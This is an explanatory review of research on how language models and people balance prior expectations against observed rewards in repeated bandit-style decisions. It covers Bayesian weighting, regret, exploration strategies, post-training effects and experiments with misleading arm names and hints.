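# How language models weigh prior beliefs against observed outcomes in repeated decisions

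## What it means to overweight a prior in a repeated decision

A large language model is a neural network that learns statistical patterns in text and generates new text. Developers now build these models into systems for scientific discovery and decision support (Chen, Lv and Xie, *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2026). Many decisions in these systems are repeated, with the model choosing an option and receiving the outcome before it chooses again. Its training text or the wording of the task usually suggests that some options are better than others, and the outcomes then provide evidence for or against that expectation. Because the outcomes are in its prompt, the model can adapt to them without any change to its internal parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some analyse it as a kind of Bayesian inference.

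Studies disagree about how well language models weigh prior beliefs against observed outcomes. Several find that models keep an expectation long after outcomes have contradicted it. Others find that models update correctly or overreact to new results. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the measurements, since an agent can keep choosing its early favourite for several reasons, only some of which involve misjudging the evidence.

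### Bayes' rule with weights

An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses: a person, an algorithm or a language model. Its prior is what it believes before it sees the outcomes in question. Its posterior is what it believes after taking them into account. Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior, and for two rival hypotheses the rule is short. Multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, and the result is the posterior odds. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and a weight on each term makes room for agents that depart from the rule:

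log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule has a = b = 1. An agent overweights its prior relative to the evidence when a/b is greater than 1.

Suppose an agent thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that a drug works, and then sees trial results that are eight times more probable if it does not. Correct updating gives odds of 4/8, or 2 to 1 against the drug. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the likelihood ratio of 8 shrinks to its square root, about 2.8, and the agent still favours the drug at 1.4 to 1. With a = 2 and b = 1, the prior odds are squared to 16, and the agent favours the drug at 2 to 1. Both agents have a/b = 2, and both reach the wrong conclusion. An agent with a = b = 0.5 correctly concludes that the drug probably does not work, but at 1.4 to 1 it is less sure than it should be. The sizes of a and b determine how confident the agent is, but the ratio a/b determines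 which hypothesis comes out ahead, so the ratio is usually what matters for a choice between two options.

Entrenchment is a change in belief that favours the starting belief more than the evidence warrants. Overreaction is a larger change in belief than the evidence warrants, as when a = 1 and b is above 1.

A language model's prior often comes from words. Researchers call this a semantic prior, meaning an expectation about reward created by an option's name or the task's description. Su, Ho and Gureckis give such an expectation a separate term in *Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task*. Their posterior is the product of a prior, the likelihood of the rewards so far, and a factor for a verbal hint such as "Arm 3 is the best", with a parameter γ that sets how much weight the hint gets. The separate term is useful because an agent might weigh rewards correctly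 and still rely too much on what someone told it.

### The bandit task, regret and two reference strategies

Most of the experiments on repeated choice use a version of the bandit task, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which an agent has K options, or arms, and T rounds. In each round, it picks one arm and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the agent. The agent does not learn what rewards the other arms would have given.

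That last condition makes the task hard. Slivkins contrasts an investor, who buys one stock but can look up how all the others did, with a news website, which shows a visitor one headline and gets no data on whether the visitor would have clicked on another. The website has to divide its rounds between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (choosing the option that looks best so far).

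Researchers usually score performance by regret, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best arm, summed over the task. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as

Regret(T) = T × r* − [r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(a_T)]

where r* is the best arm's mean reward and r(a_t) is the mean reward of the arm the agent chose in round t. Mean rewards stand in the formula in place of actual payouts, which takes the luck of individual draws out of the score and keeps regret from ever being negative. The total also splits by arm: take the gap between an arm's mean and the best arm's mean, multiply it by the number of times the agent pulled that arm, and add up the results. An agent that never stops pulling an inferior arm at a steady rate has regret that grows in proportion to T. Good strategies do much better than that, and two of them recur as yardsticks for language models.

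Upper confidence bound (UCB) strategies estimate each arm's reward optimistically by adding a bonus to its average reward so far. The bonus is typically proportional to √(log t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The algorithm then pulls the arm with the highest total. A rarely pulled arm keeps a large bonus, so the algorithm returns to it until there is enough data to dismiss it.

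Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, starts from a prior and keeps a posterior for each arm. In each round it draws a mean reward for each arm from that arm's posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore picks each arm with its posterior probability of being the best. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. The agent has tried two arms about a thousand times each and estimates their success rates at about 0.6 and 0.4. It has tried the third only a few times and also estimates its rate at 0.4. Thompson sampling pulls the 0.6 arm about 82% of the time, the well-tested 0.4 arm practically never, and the barely tested arm about 18% of the time, because that arm could still be the best.

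Both strategies have guaranteed limits on their regret. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, were the first to prove that the expected regret of Thompson sampling grows only with the logarithm of T. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which uses UCB and Thompson sampling as baselines, notes that the regret of both is close to the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee. Comparing a model with these baselines shows how much reward it loses but not why. A model with high regret may have a bad prior, a bad way of updating it, or neither.

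### A worked example

When rewards are wins or losses, a Beta distribution can conveniently represent a belief about an arm's success rate. Its two numbers act as counts of wins and losses. Beta(8,2) has a mean of 8/10, or 0.80, and carries about as much weight as ten past observations. Russo and colleagues explain that the correct update is to add one to the first number for each win and one to the second for each loss.

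Suppose an agent has a Beta(8,2) prior on arm A's win rate, and A then wins 3 of 10 pulls. The correct update adds 3 wins and 7 losses, giving Beta(11,9), with a mean of 0.55. A second agent has the same prior but counts each outcome at half weight, so its prior weight is a = 1 and its evidence weight is b = 0.5. It adds 1.5 wins and 3.5 losses, giving Beta(9.5,5.5), with a mean of 0.63. If both agents know that arm B wins 60% of the time and pick the arm with the higher mean, the first switches to B while the second stays with A.

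The error reduces wins only temporarily. If A keeps winning 3 times in 10, the correct updater's estimate drops below 0.60 after about 7 pulls, and the half-weight agent's after about 14. If A's true rate is 0.30, each pull of A adds 0.30 to regret, so the delay of about 7 pulls loses roughly two wins. Any agent with b above zero that keeps pulling A will eventually lower its estimate below 0.60.

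Choosing by the mean alone, however, ignores the value of learning more. Under Beta(11,9), A still has about a one-in-three chance of paying more than 0.60, so Thompson sampling at this point would keep pulling A in about a third of rounds. An agent that occasionally returns to A after a bad run is therefore not necessarily entrenched.

### Four reasons for staying with an expectation

The agent that stays with A after 3 wins in 10 may have updated correctly from a strong prior, even if that prior was a poor one to hold. With a Beta(80,20) prior, also centred on 0.80, the same ten outcomes lower the mean only to 0.75, so staying is the right decision. In the limiting case, the prior gives some possibility a probability of exactly zero, and no evidence can raise that probability. In the model of Su and colleagues, for example, the hint "Arm 1 is more than 25" rules out every value up to 25.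 If the hint is false, an agent that updates correctly will never arrive at the true value, however many low rewards it observes.

The agent may instead have given the evidence too little weight. It can be impossible to distinguish this from a strong prior using choices alone. An agent that starts at Beta(16,4) and updates correctly has the same mean, after every possible sequence of wins and losses, as an agent that starts at Beta(8,2) and counts each outcome at half weight. After the ten pulls above, both means are 0.63. Researchers often estimate a learning rate (the share of each surprise that an agent adds to an option's estimated value) from choices, and this estimate has the same ambiguity. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to know how strong the prior was. The experimenter can supply the prior, for instance by telling the agent that A won 8 of 10 earlier trials,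 or ask the agent for a range as well as a best guess before it sees any outcomes. The range helps because Beta(16,4) implies a noticeably narrower one than Beta(8,2). If the posterior then moves less than Bayes' rule requires, this suggests that the agent underweighted the evidence. If b is zero, the agent would choose the same way even if the experimenter replaced the true outcomes with randomly shuffled ones.

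A third possibility is that the agent never gathered the evidence that would have changed its choice. Russo and colleagues demonstrate this with a greedy algorithm, which always picks the arm with the highest current estimate. They take three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a uniform prior on each, so every estimate begins at 0.5. If the algorithm tries the 0.7 arm twice and succeeds both times, its estimate for that arm rises to 0.75 while the others remain at 0.5, so it keeps pulling the 0.7 arm. The estimate settles at the accurate value of 0.7, and the algorithm may never try the 0.9 arm even though it made every update correctly. In their ten thousand simulated runs of a thousand rounds each, the greedy algorithm often got stuck this way, while Thompson sampling had found the best arm by the end of the great majority of runs.

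An agent that under-explores in this way corrects priors that are too optimistic but not those that are too pessimistic, because it tries the arms it overrates and avoids the ones it underrates. Counts of how often the agent tried each arm reveal the problem, and showing it outcomes from the neglected arms tests for it directly. If the agent then switches, its updating was sound but it had sampled those arms too little. If it doesn't switch, something other than under-exploration must explain its choices.

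Finally, the agent's belief may have changed while its choice did not. This can be correct. If B pays 0.50 instead of 0.60, an agent whose estimate for A has fallen from 0.80 to 0.55 should still choose A. It can also be a failure to act on a belief, as when an agent reports 0.55 for A, knows that B pays 0.60, and picks A every time. An experimenter can detect either case by asking for an estimate with each choice, or by varying what B pays to find the point at which the agent switches. However, asking for an estimate may change what the agent chooses.

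These reasons can combine. An agent that discounts a run of losses on its favourite arm also has less incentive to try the alternatives, so it collects less evidence that might correct its prior.

### Conservatism in people

From the 1960s on, psychologists studied the same question in people, using tasks that removed most of these ambiguities. In the typical design, an experimenter draws poker chips from one of two bags with known mixtures of colours, and participants estimate the probability that the chips came from a particular bag. Because the experimenter sets the prior and supplies the evidence, and participants report a belief instead of making a choice, their answers mainly reflect how much weight they give to the evidence.

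Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments of this type and found that people usually revised their estimates less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Edwards called this conservatism. It did not depend on the prior probabilities, which suggests a low b more than a high a, and it was weaker when each piece of evidence was less informative. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, which dates from 1968, estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should have. This corresponds to a b between 0.2 and 0.5 in the weighted rule. He thought the main cause was that people combined the observations badly, even though they understood each one well enough.

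Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of errors in probabilistic reasoning still concluded that underinference was "by far the dominant direction of bias". However, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) argues that the direction of the error depends on how informative the evidence is, and that earlier experiments had covered only part of the range. Benjamin's survey included more than 500 experimental treatments with simple two-way signals, and in all of them the signal was right at least 60% of the time. Augenblick and colleagues started 500 people at even odds and gave them single signals of 16 different strengths. The logarithm of even odds is zero, so the weight a drops out and the answers measure b alone.

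People gave too little weight to signals that were right more than about 64% of the time and too much weight to weaker ones. They treated the weakest signals as twice as strong as they were. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted, b is about 0.73 for a signal that is right 90% of the time and about 1.6 for one that is right 52% of the time. The same people can therefore seem to underreact or overreact depending on which signals an experimenter uses. Some of the conflict among studies of language models probably has a similar cause.

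In the same experiments, people also responded too little to the number of signals they received. This matters for repeated decisions because a bandit task provides its evidence as a long series of individually weak outcomes. Someone who updates as these people did could overreact to a single surprising pull and still be too slow to accept the combined evidence of fifty pulls.

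## Theory: where a model's prior comes from and when it should give way

In the experiments with bags of poker chips, the experimenter set the prior, whereas a language model's prior comes from training. A common account of how the model uses that prior treats in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The account begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts it better if it can infer from the first sentences what kind of text it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call such a hidden pattern a concept. They argue that the same ability explains why a model can continue a list of names and nationalities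 that it has never seen. Their equation for the model's prediction is

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor on the right is the probability of an output given a particular concept. The second is that concept's posterior weight, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the concept's prior times the probability of the prompt under that concept. The prior reflects how often the concept lay behind documents in training. The integral adds up the product of the two factors over all concepts, so the prediction is a weighted average, and the prompt changes the weights.

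For an arm with only two possible win rates, the integral becomes a sum of two terms. A model that assigns 99% probability to a rate of 0.75 and 1% to a rate of 0.25 predicts a win with probability 0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.745.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions, such a predictor approaches the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate. The model must match its training distribution exactly, and the right concept must have a prior above zero. The examples must also distinguish that concept from the others by more than the error caused by the prompt's format, which is unusual because ordinary documents are rarely lists of unrelated examples. Small networks they trained on artificial text learned in context, and learned better with more examples and with longer ones.

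It is less clear that large models work this way. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a learning curve with one term for the prior and another for how much each example counts, which corresponds to the weight b. In small models trained on data with a known uniform prior, the fitted priors were also roughly uniform. Arora and colleagues then fitted the curve to seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Three curves with no Bayesian basis did about as well, and they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. Coin-flip experiments are a more direct test because the correct posterior is known.

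*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of what the prior contains. In the study, a language model wrote about 10,000 small prediction problems, such as estimating weight from calories eaten. About 75% of the relationships were linear, and most of the lines sloped upwards, much as in real datasets. A separate network trained on these problems had a little over half as much error when learning rising lines as when learning falling ones. Such expectations help when a new task resembles the training data but slow learning when it does not.

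### How much evidence should overturn a prior

Under Bayes' rule, each outcome adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log odds. The average size of this step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another. If an arm's true win rate is p and the agent expects q, the divergence per pull is

D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

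and the number of pulls that brings the odds to even is, on average, about ln(prior odds)/D.

Suppose an agent holds odds of 99 to 1 that an arm pays out with probability 0.75 rather than 0.25, and the true probability is 0.25. Each pull then lowers the log odds by an average of D = 0.25 × ln(1/3) + 0.75 × ln 3 = 0.549. Since ln(99)/0.549 = 8.4, 8 or 9 pulls should bring the odds to about even. Each loss divides the odds by three and each win multiplies them by three, so the agent first favours 0.25 when losses outnumber wins by five, which takes ten pulls on average.

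| Pulls | Typical result | Odds that the rate is 0.75 | Predicted chance of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 99 to 1 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 1 win, 3 losses | 11 to 1 | 0.708 |
| 8 | 2 wins, 6 losses | 1.2 to 1 | 0.525 |
| 12 | 3 wins, 9 losses | 1 to 7.4 | 0.310 |

The first four pulls supply nearly half the evidence needed but lower the prediction by less than 0.04. An experimenter who stopped there might conclude that the agent was ignoring its losses, even though it had updated perfectly.

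The delay depends only weakly on how confident the agent was. Making the prior ten times stronger, at 990 to 1, adds about four pulls. The gap between the two rates matters far more. If the rates are 0.55 and 0.45, D falls to 0.020 and the same 99 to 1 prior should outweigh the evidence for about 229 pulls. An agent would then be correct to keep its initial belief throughout a 50-pull task, though doing so in the first case would be a clear error. Counting each outcome at half weight doubles either delay.

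The agent also needs a hypothesis close to the truth. If the arm's true rate is 0.40, an agent that considers only 0.75 and 0.25 will reach even odds after about 21 pulls and then become almost certain of 0.25, because it is closer to 0.40. At a true rate of 0.50, the evidence favours neither hypothesis on average.

Real models seem to follow the S-shaped path in the table, though evidence seems to accumulate more slowly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, up to 128 examples of answers it would not normally give. Its behaviour changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. A formula that adds evidence to the log prior odds predicted held-out response probabilities with a correlation of 0.98, but only if evidence grew in proportion to the number of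 examples raised to a power below one.

Discounting additional evidence in this way would matter a great deal in a long task. If n pulls counted only as the square root of n, for example, it would take about 70 pulls instead of 8 or 9 to overcome the 99 to 1 prior. People similarly responded too little to the number of signals. The discount is not necessarily a mistake in a language model, because sentences in a document often repeat one another and repeated evidence should count less. But pulls of a bandit arm are independent, so discounting them would be an error.

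### When correct updating leaves a wrong prior in place

All of this assumes that the agent keeps sampling the arm it is wrong about. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.7 from arm A and 0.5 from arm B, when the true averages are 0.6 and 0.8. A greedy agent starts with A. Its estimate for A falls towards 0.6, which is correct and still above 0.5, so it keeps choosing A. Outcomes from A are equally probable whatever B's average reward is, so D is zero for any question about B. The agent's belief about B therefore never changes, and it loses an average of 0.2 per round for as long as the task lasts.

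The agent tries B only if a run of bad luck on A pushes its estimate for A below 0.5. With a Beta(7,3) prior on A, this happens if losses ever outnumber wins by five. When A wins 60% of the time, the chance of that is (0.4/0.6)⁵, or about 13%, so the agent never tries B in the other 87% of runs. With a Beta(70,30) prior, it almost never tries B.

Economists call this incomplete learning, and the classical result comes from Rothschild (1974), whose *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* treated a seller's possible prices as the arms of a bandit. Even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) summarise the result in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. The seller discounts the future, so at some point another experiment costs more than the information is worth. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary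 Responses* (2019) points out that the result depends on discounting, because the corresponding optimal rule without it leads to complete learning. An agent that fails to find the best arm may therefore still have followed a good strategy, and an experimenter has to consider how many rounds the agent had left to benefit from learning more.

Learning can also stop while outcomes keep arriving. Harrison and colleagues consider a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true. In one example, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both curves give 0.5 at a price of 1, so a sale or a refusal at that price has a likelihood ratio of 1. A seller who gives the second curve a probability of two thirds and maximizes expected revenue from the next customer will charge 1. The seller's belief then stays at two thirds, and the seller keeps losing 6% or 8% of the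 attainable revenue, depending on which curve is true. They showed that modest changes to the policy, which keep the seller away from uninformative prices, hold the total expected loss below a fixed bound.

### Flipped labels and model size

Most of the evidence on how strongly a model's prior holds against contrary examples comes from classification tasks, which involve no exploration. The experimenter puts labelled examples in the prompt but swaps the labels, so that favourable film reviews are marked "negative". The model then labels new reviews, and the experimenter scores its answers against the true labels. On a two-way task, accuracy below 50% means the examples have overridden the usual meaning of the labels.

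*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023), the best-known early study, gave models 16 examples per class. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, then a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Small models changed little and often stayed at or above chance. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models presumably also have stronger semantic priors, so their use of the evidence must have improved more than their priors strengthened. A second test supports this. When "foo" and "bar" replaced the meaningful labels, which removed the semantic prior, large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost a lot.

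Later work on small models is mixed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concludes that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels. With eight flipped examples, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film-review sentences fell from 90.4% to 47.4%. A model whose odds had reached about even would score roughly that, and the result leaves open what eighty examples would do. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with under 1.5 billion parameters, learned flipped versions of tasks that depend on understanding a given text. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that examples alone worked badly on a flipped reasoning task and that fine-tuning worked much better. Model size, the task and the number of examples all seem to matter, and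 none of these models is close to the current frontier.

### Effects of post-training

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training, which includes instruction tuning (further training on requests and good responses) and training on human preferences. In theory, this should strengthen some priors. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) analyses the standard objective, which rewards preferred answers and penalises departures from the original model. If every answer of one kind earns at least Δ more reward than every answer of another kind, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first kind over the second by at least exp(βΔ), which adds at least βΔ to the log odds. A weaker penalty means a larger β. If that shift carried over unchanged to prompts that contain evidence, a βΔ of 4.6 would turn even odds into 99 to 1, and the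 agent in the earlier example would need another 8 or 9 pulls.

Wei and colleagues found that Google's original PaLM models reached accuracies as low as 31% when the labels in the examples were flipped, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. When the labels were replaced with "foo" and "bar", however, the tuned versions did better than the originals. Instruction tuning had improved the models' ability to learn from examples, but it had strengthened their semantic prior even more.

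*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three open models on tasks where the prompt supplies information the model could not already have, such as one person's earlier survey answers. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary capability tests, where examples mainly elicit abilities the model already has, accuracy fell in only 2 of 24.

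Tuning often reduced accuracy only slightly but changed confidence more. When Gemma-3-12B predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, tuning lowered its accuracy from 42.1% to 40.4% and the probability it typically gave to the person's actual answer from about 22% to under 2%. An agent this overconfident may explore little. Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: very strong priors, too much training on questions with a single right answer, and overfitting to benchmarks. They did not test which is right.

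Two studies examined what post-training changes, and they partly disagree. Arora and colleagues found that in small models trained on artificial text, modest fine-tuning mainly shifted the prior and left the model's knowledge of each task in place. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. If fine-tuning leaves that knowledge in place, enough examples should always bring the old behaviour back.

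Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions. As training went on, the models increasingly failed to answer from the other side even when told to. They also increasingly failed to identify which answer the other side would give, which a stronger prior alone would not explain. But a little training on identification alone raised Llama-3.1's scores from near zero to over 90% on both tests, and the model largely kept its trained preference. The initial training was deliberately one-sided, and the tests used instructions rather than examples, so the study is weaker evidence about repeated decisions than the results of Sorensen and colleagues.

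Post-training also makes the research on people a less reliable guide to how models behave. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that post-trained models predicted people's choices in psychology experiments less well than their pretrained versions, and that the gap was wider in newer models. They did not measure how much weight the models gave their priors.

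### Predictions that experiments can test

If a model updates correctly, the time it takes to abandon its favourite arm should grow with the logarithm of its prior odds and shrink as the arms become easier to tell apart. If it underweights evidence by a constant factor, every delay should lengthen in the same proportion. If evidence accumulates as Bigelow and colleagues found, long delays should stretch much more than short ones, so the model should look close to correct in a ten-round task but much too slow to switch in a task of several hundred rounds.

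Another test is to replace the meaningful option names with neutral ones such as "foo" and "bar". A model that adapted slowly because of a semantic prior should then adapt normally, while one that underweights outcomes should still be slow. Comparing pretrained and post-trained versions of a model with both kinds of names would show whether post-training acts mainly through the prior.

A greedy agent that underestimates an arm should keep underestimating it until an experimenter shows it the arm's outcomes. Shuffling the outcomes should change the choices of any agent that uses them, even one with a strong prior, if the task is long enough for the true outcomes to have changed which arm it prefers.

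## Bandit experiments that plant an expectation through names, hints or personas

Giving the same arms meaningful names in some runs and neutral names in others shows how far a model's choices depend on the names. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) made this comparison with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main condition, these payouts never varied. The model had ten choices. Each prompt included the total number of choices and the number of the current one, then listed each arm's name, how often the model had picked it and its average reward so far. The prompt described the rewards as draws from Gaussian distributions with unknown means and gave no range for the rewards.

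The scenario was a plain bandit problem, a farm, or a website that recommends clothes to users in a stated climate. The arms had four kinds of names. Rank labels were "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward". Sentiment labels were adjectives such as "fabulous", "typical" and "awful". World-knowledge labels depended on the scenario. The farm's were "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert", and the plain bandit had none. Random strings such as "f4tjo5" served as the control. Each kind except the control had a helpful version, which gave the attractive name to the best arm, and a misleading version, which swapped the names of the best and worst arms.

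Austin and colleagues ran each condition ten times on three models. The two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, could write only 150 tokens (roughly a hundred words) of reasoning before each choice. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had no such limit. The baseline was UCB1, a standard upper confidence bound algorithm that uses only the rewards.

They reported regret as a share of the maximum, the 500 points lost by choosing the worst arm ten times. An agent that tries each arm once and then keeps to the best one loses 25 + 50 = 75 points, a regret of 0.15, which is also what UCB1 scored.

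| Model | Names and scenario | Regret, helpful | Regret, misleading | Arms tried, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | rank, plain bandit | 0.00 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | sentiment, plain bandit | 0.09 | 0.29 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | world knowledge, farm | 0.10 | 0.28 | 2.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | rank, clothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | sentiment, farm | 0.43 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | rank, farm | 0.15 | 0.17 | 3.0 |
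| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | world knowledge, clothing | 0.07 | 0.56 | 2.2 |

With random strings in the plain bandit, Qwen tried all three arms in every run and had a regret of 0.16. Misleading rank labels raised this to 0.79. In the clothing task, swapping the rank labels moved OLMo from the best possible score to the worst. Gemini behaved much like UCB1 with random strings and with either version of the sentiment labels, scoring 0.15 each time. With three arms, it failed badly only when given world-knowledge labels in the clothing task. With five arms, it also did badly with misleading rank labels in the plain bandit, where its regret was 0.60, compared with 0.27 for three arms. Adding noise to the rewards changed little. Austin and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs per condition is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

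### Where the lost reward went

Counting the arms a model tried helps show whether it discounted outcomes it had seen or never tried the better arms. In the clothing task with misleading rank labels, OLMo picked the worst arm in every round of every run, so all of its regret came from never trying the better arms, a case of incomplete learning. A payout of 25 did not contradict the name "Highest Reward", because the prompt gave no range and the other arms might have paid less.

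Qwen's result with rank labels in the plain bandit is harder to break down. The model tried an average of 1.7 arms over ten runs, so between three and six runs never left the first arm. Those runs account for between 38% and 76% of the total regret. The rest came from runs that tried a second or third arm, and we can't tell from the averages whether those runs explored late or went back to an arm they had already found to be worse.

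The farm task with world-knowledge labels is more informative about updating, because at least nine of Qwen's ten runs tried all three fields. Qwen lost an average of 107.5 points in the first three rounds and 30 in the remaining seven. Each return to "Productive Grassland" would have lost 50 points, and some of the 30 points were lost trying a new field for the first time. So Qwen mostly kept choosing "Arid Desert" once it had seen that field yield 75 points, with little sign that it underweighted the outcomes.

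OLMo under-explored even when the names meant nothing. With random strings it scored 0.47 in both the farm and the clothing tasks, below the 0.50 that an agent would average by picking an arm at random and never leaving it. Meaningful names mainly changed which arm OLMo started on. Qwen3-8B also under-explored with random strings, trying only 1.6 arms per run, while the 14-billion-parameter version tried all three.

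The prompt's layout also affected the results. When Austin and colleagues replaced the averages with a full list of past choices and rewards, Qwen3-32B tried 2.2 arms instead of 3.0 when the arms were named with random strings. With misleading rank labels in the plain bandit, its regret rose to 1.00.

Gemini's failure in the clothing task looks mixed, though mostly of the same kind. An agent that picks the favoured item once and the middle one nine times has a regret of 0.55, very close to Gemini's 0.56. Austin and colleagues published the model's reasoning from one run in which the user lived in a cold climate. The rewards were 25 for a flannel shirt, 50 for a midweight t-shirt and 75 for a tank top. The model never tried the tank top, which it dismissed as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold.

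In the same run, the model went back to the flannel shirt after two trials of it had averaged 25 points, on the grounds that the shirt's true average might be higher. This looks like discounting an outcome, but it was partly excusable because the prompt showed only averages, so the model could not see that the payouts never varied. Going back to the flannel shirt lost 25 points compared with choosing the t-shirt, and each choice of the t-shirt lost 25 points compared with choosing the tank top.

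### When staying with a name is reasonable

Whether a model should have tried the other arms depends on how much reason it had to trust the names. Suppose nine choices remain, and another arm is either better or worse than the current favourite by the same amount. Trying it once loses that amount once if it is worse and gains it nine times if it is better, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance that the arm is better exceeds one in ten. With k choices left, the threshold is 1/(k + 1), so exploring is most valuable at the start.

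An agent should therefore stick with its first choice only if it is more than 90% sure that the name is accurate. "Highest Reward" might justify that much confidence, because it reads as a statement about the payouts and nothing in the standard prompt suggested that it could be false (adding a warning usually reduced the regret). The rank-label results, though the most dramatic in the study, may therefore reflect a strong prior more than any error in handling evidence. Such confidence in a word like "fabulous" is much harder to defend, yet with misleading sentiment labels in the clothing task, OLMo tried only one arm per run and scored 0.90.

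Meaningful names usually help. Austin and colleagues build on an earlier finding that language models learn more slowly in tasks of this kind when experimenters remove the semantic labels. Their own results suggest this is partly because meaningful labels leave a model less to learn. With helpful rank labels, Qwen's regret in the plain bandit was 0.00, compared with 0.16 with random strings, and the difference is almost exactly the regret from trying each arm once. A model can therefore look like a faster learner with meaningful labels even if it weighs each outcome in the same way.

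### Why negative rewards triggered exploration

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the arms returned −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the arms stayed the same, but the models explored far more. With misleading rank labels in the clothing task, Qwen's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15. OLMo's fell from 1.00 to 0.38, and it tried 2.5 arms per run instead of one. With misleading world-knowledge labels in the same task, Gemini's regret fell from 0.56 to 0.27.

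A second experiment isolated the response to a single reward. Austin and colleagues forced the model to choose the arm with the attractive name first and varied its payout from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They then recorded whether the model switched arms on the next choice, with 20 runs per configuration. Because every run began with the same kind of arm, differences in the first choice could not affect the result. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch after a negative payout, and their switching rates changed abruptly near zero. Gemini showed the effect only with world-knowledge labels in the clothing task. The size of the payout had no consistent effect.

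Austin and colleagues think the models expect rewards on a certain scale because they learned from their training text how people normally report rewards. A simple greedy rule would produce much the same pattern. An agent that assumes an untried arm pays about zero will keep any arm that pays more than that and leave any arm that pays less. Stating the range of possible rewards in the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations, since a model told that payouts run from 0 to 100 would have reason to treat 25 as low.

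Either way, the models were responding to outcomes. Subtracting a constant from the payouts was enough to make OLMo leave the arm, so its regret of 1.00 doesn't show that it ignored its rewards completely (b = 0 in the weighted form of Bayes' rule). The same model can therefore look entrenched or adaptive depending on where the experimenter sets the zero point of the payouts.

### Verbal hints and the model Centaur

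An experimenter can also give the arms neutral names and make a separate claim about them. Su and colleagues did this with 63 people, who each played 15 games. Each game had five arms and 20 choices, and in most games a one-sentence hint stayed visible throughout. In one example, the arms had average rewards of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70. The most helpful hint identified the best arm, and the misleading one said that the arm averaging 20 was better than the arm averaging 60. A Bayesian agent and Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices, played the same games.

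With the misleading hint, all three kinds of player at first chose the best arm less often than with no hint. They chose it more often as the game went on, but they still performed worse overall. Su and colleagues conclude that all of them learned from their rewards that the hint was false.

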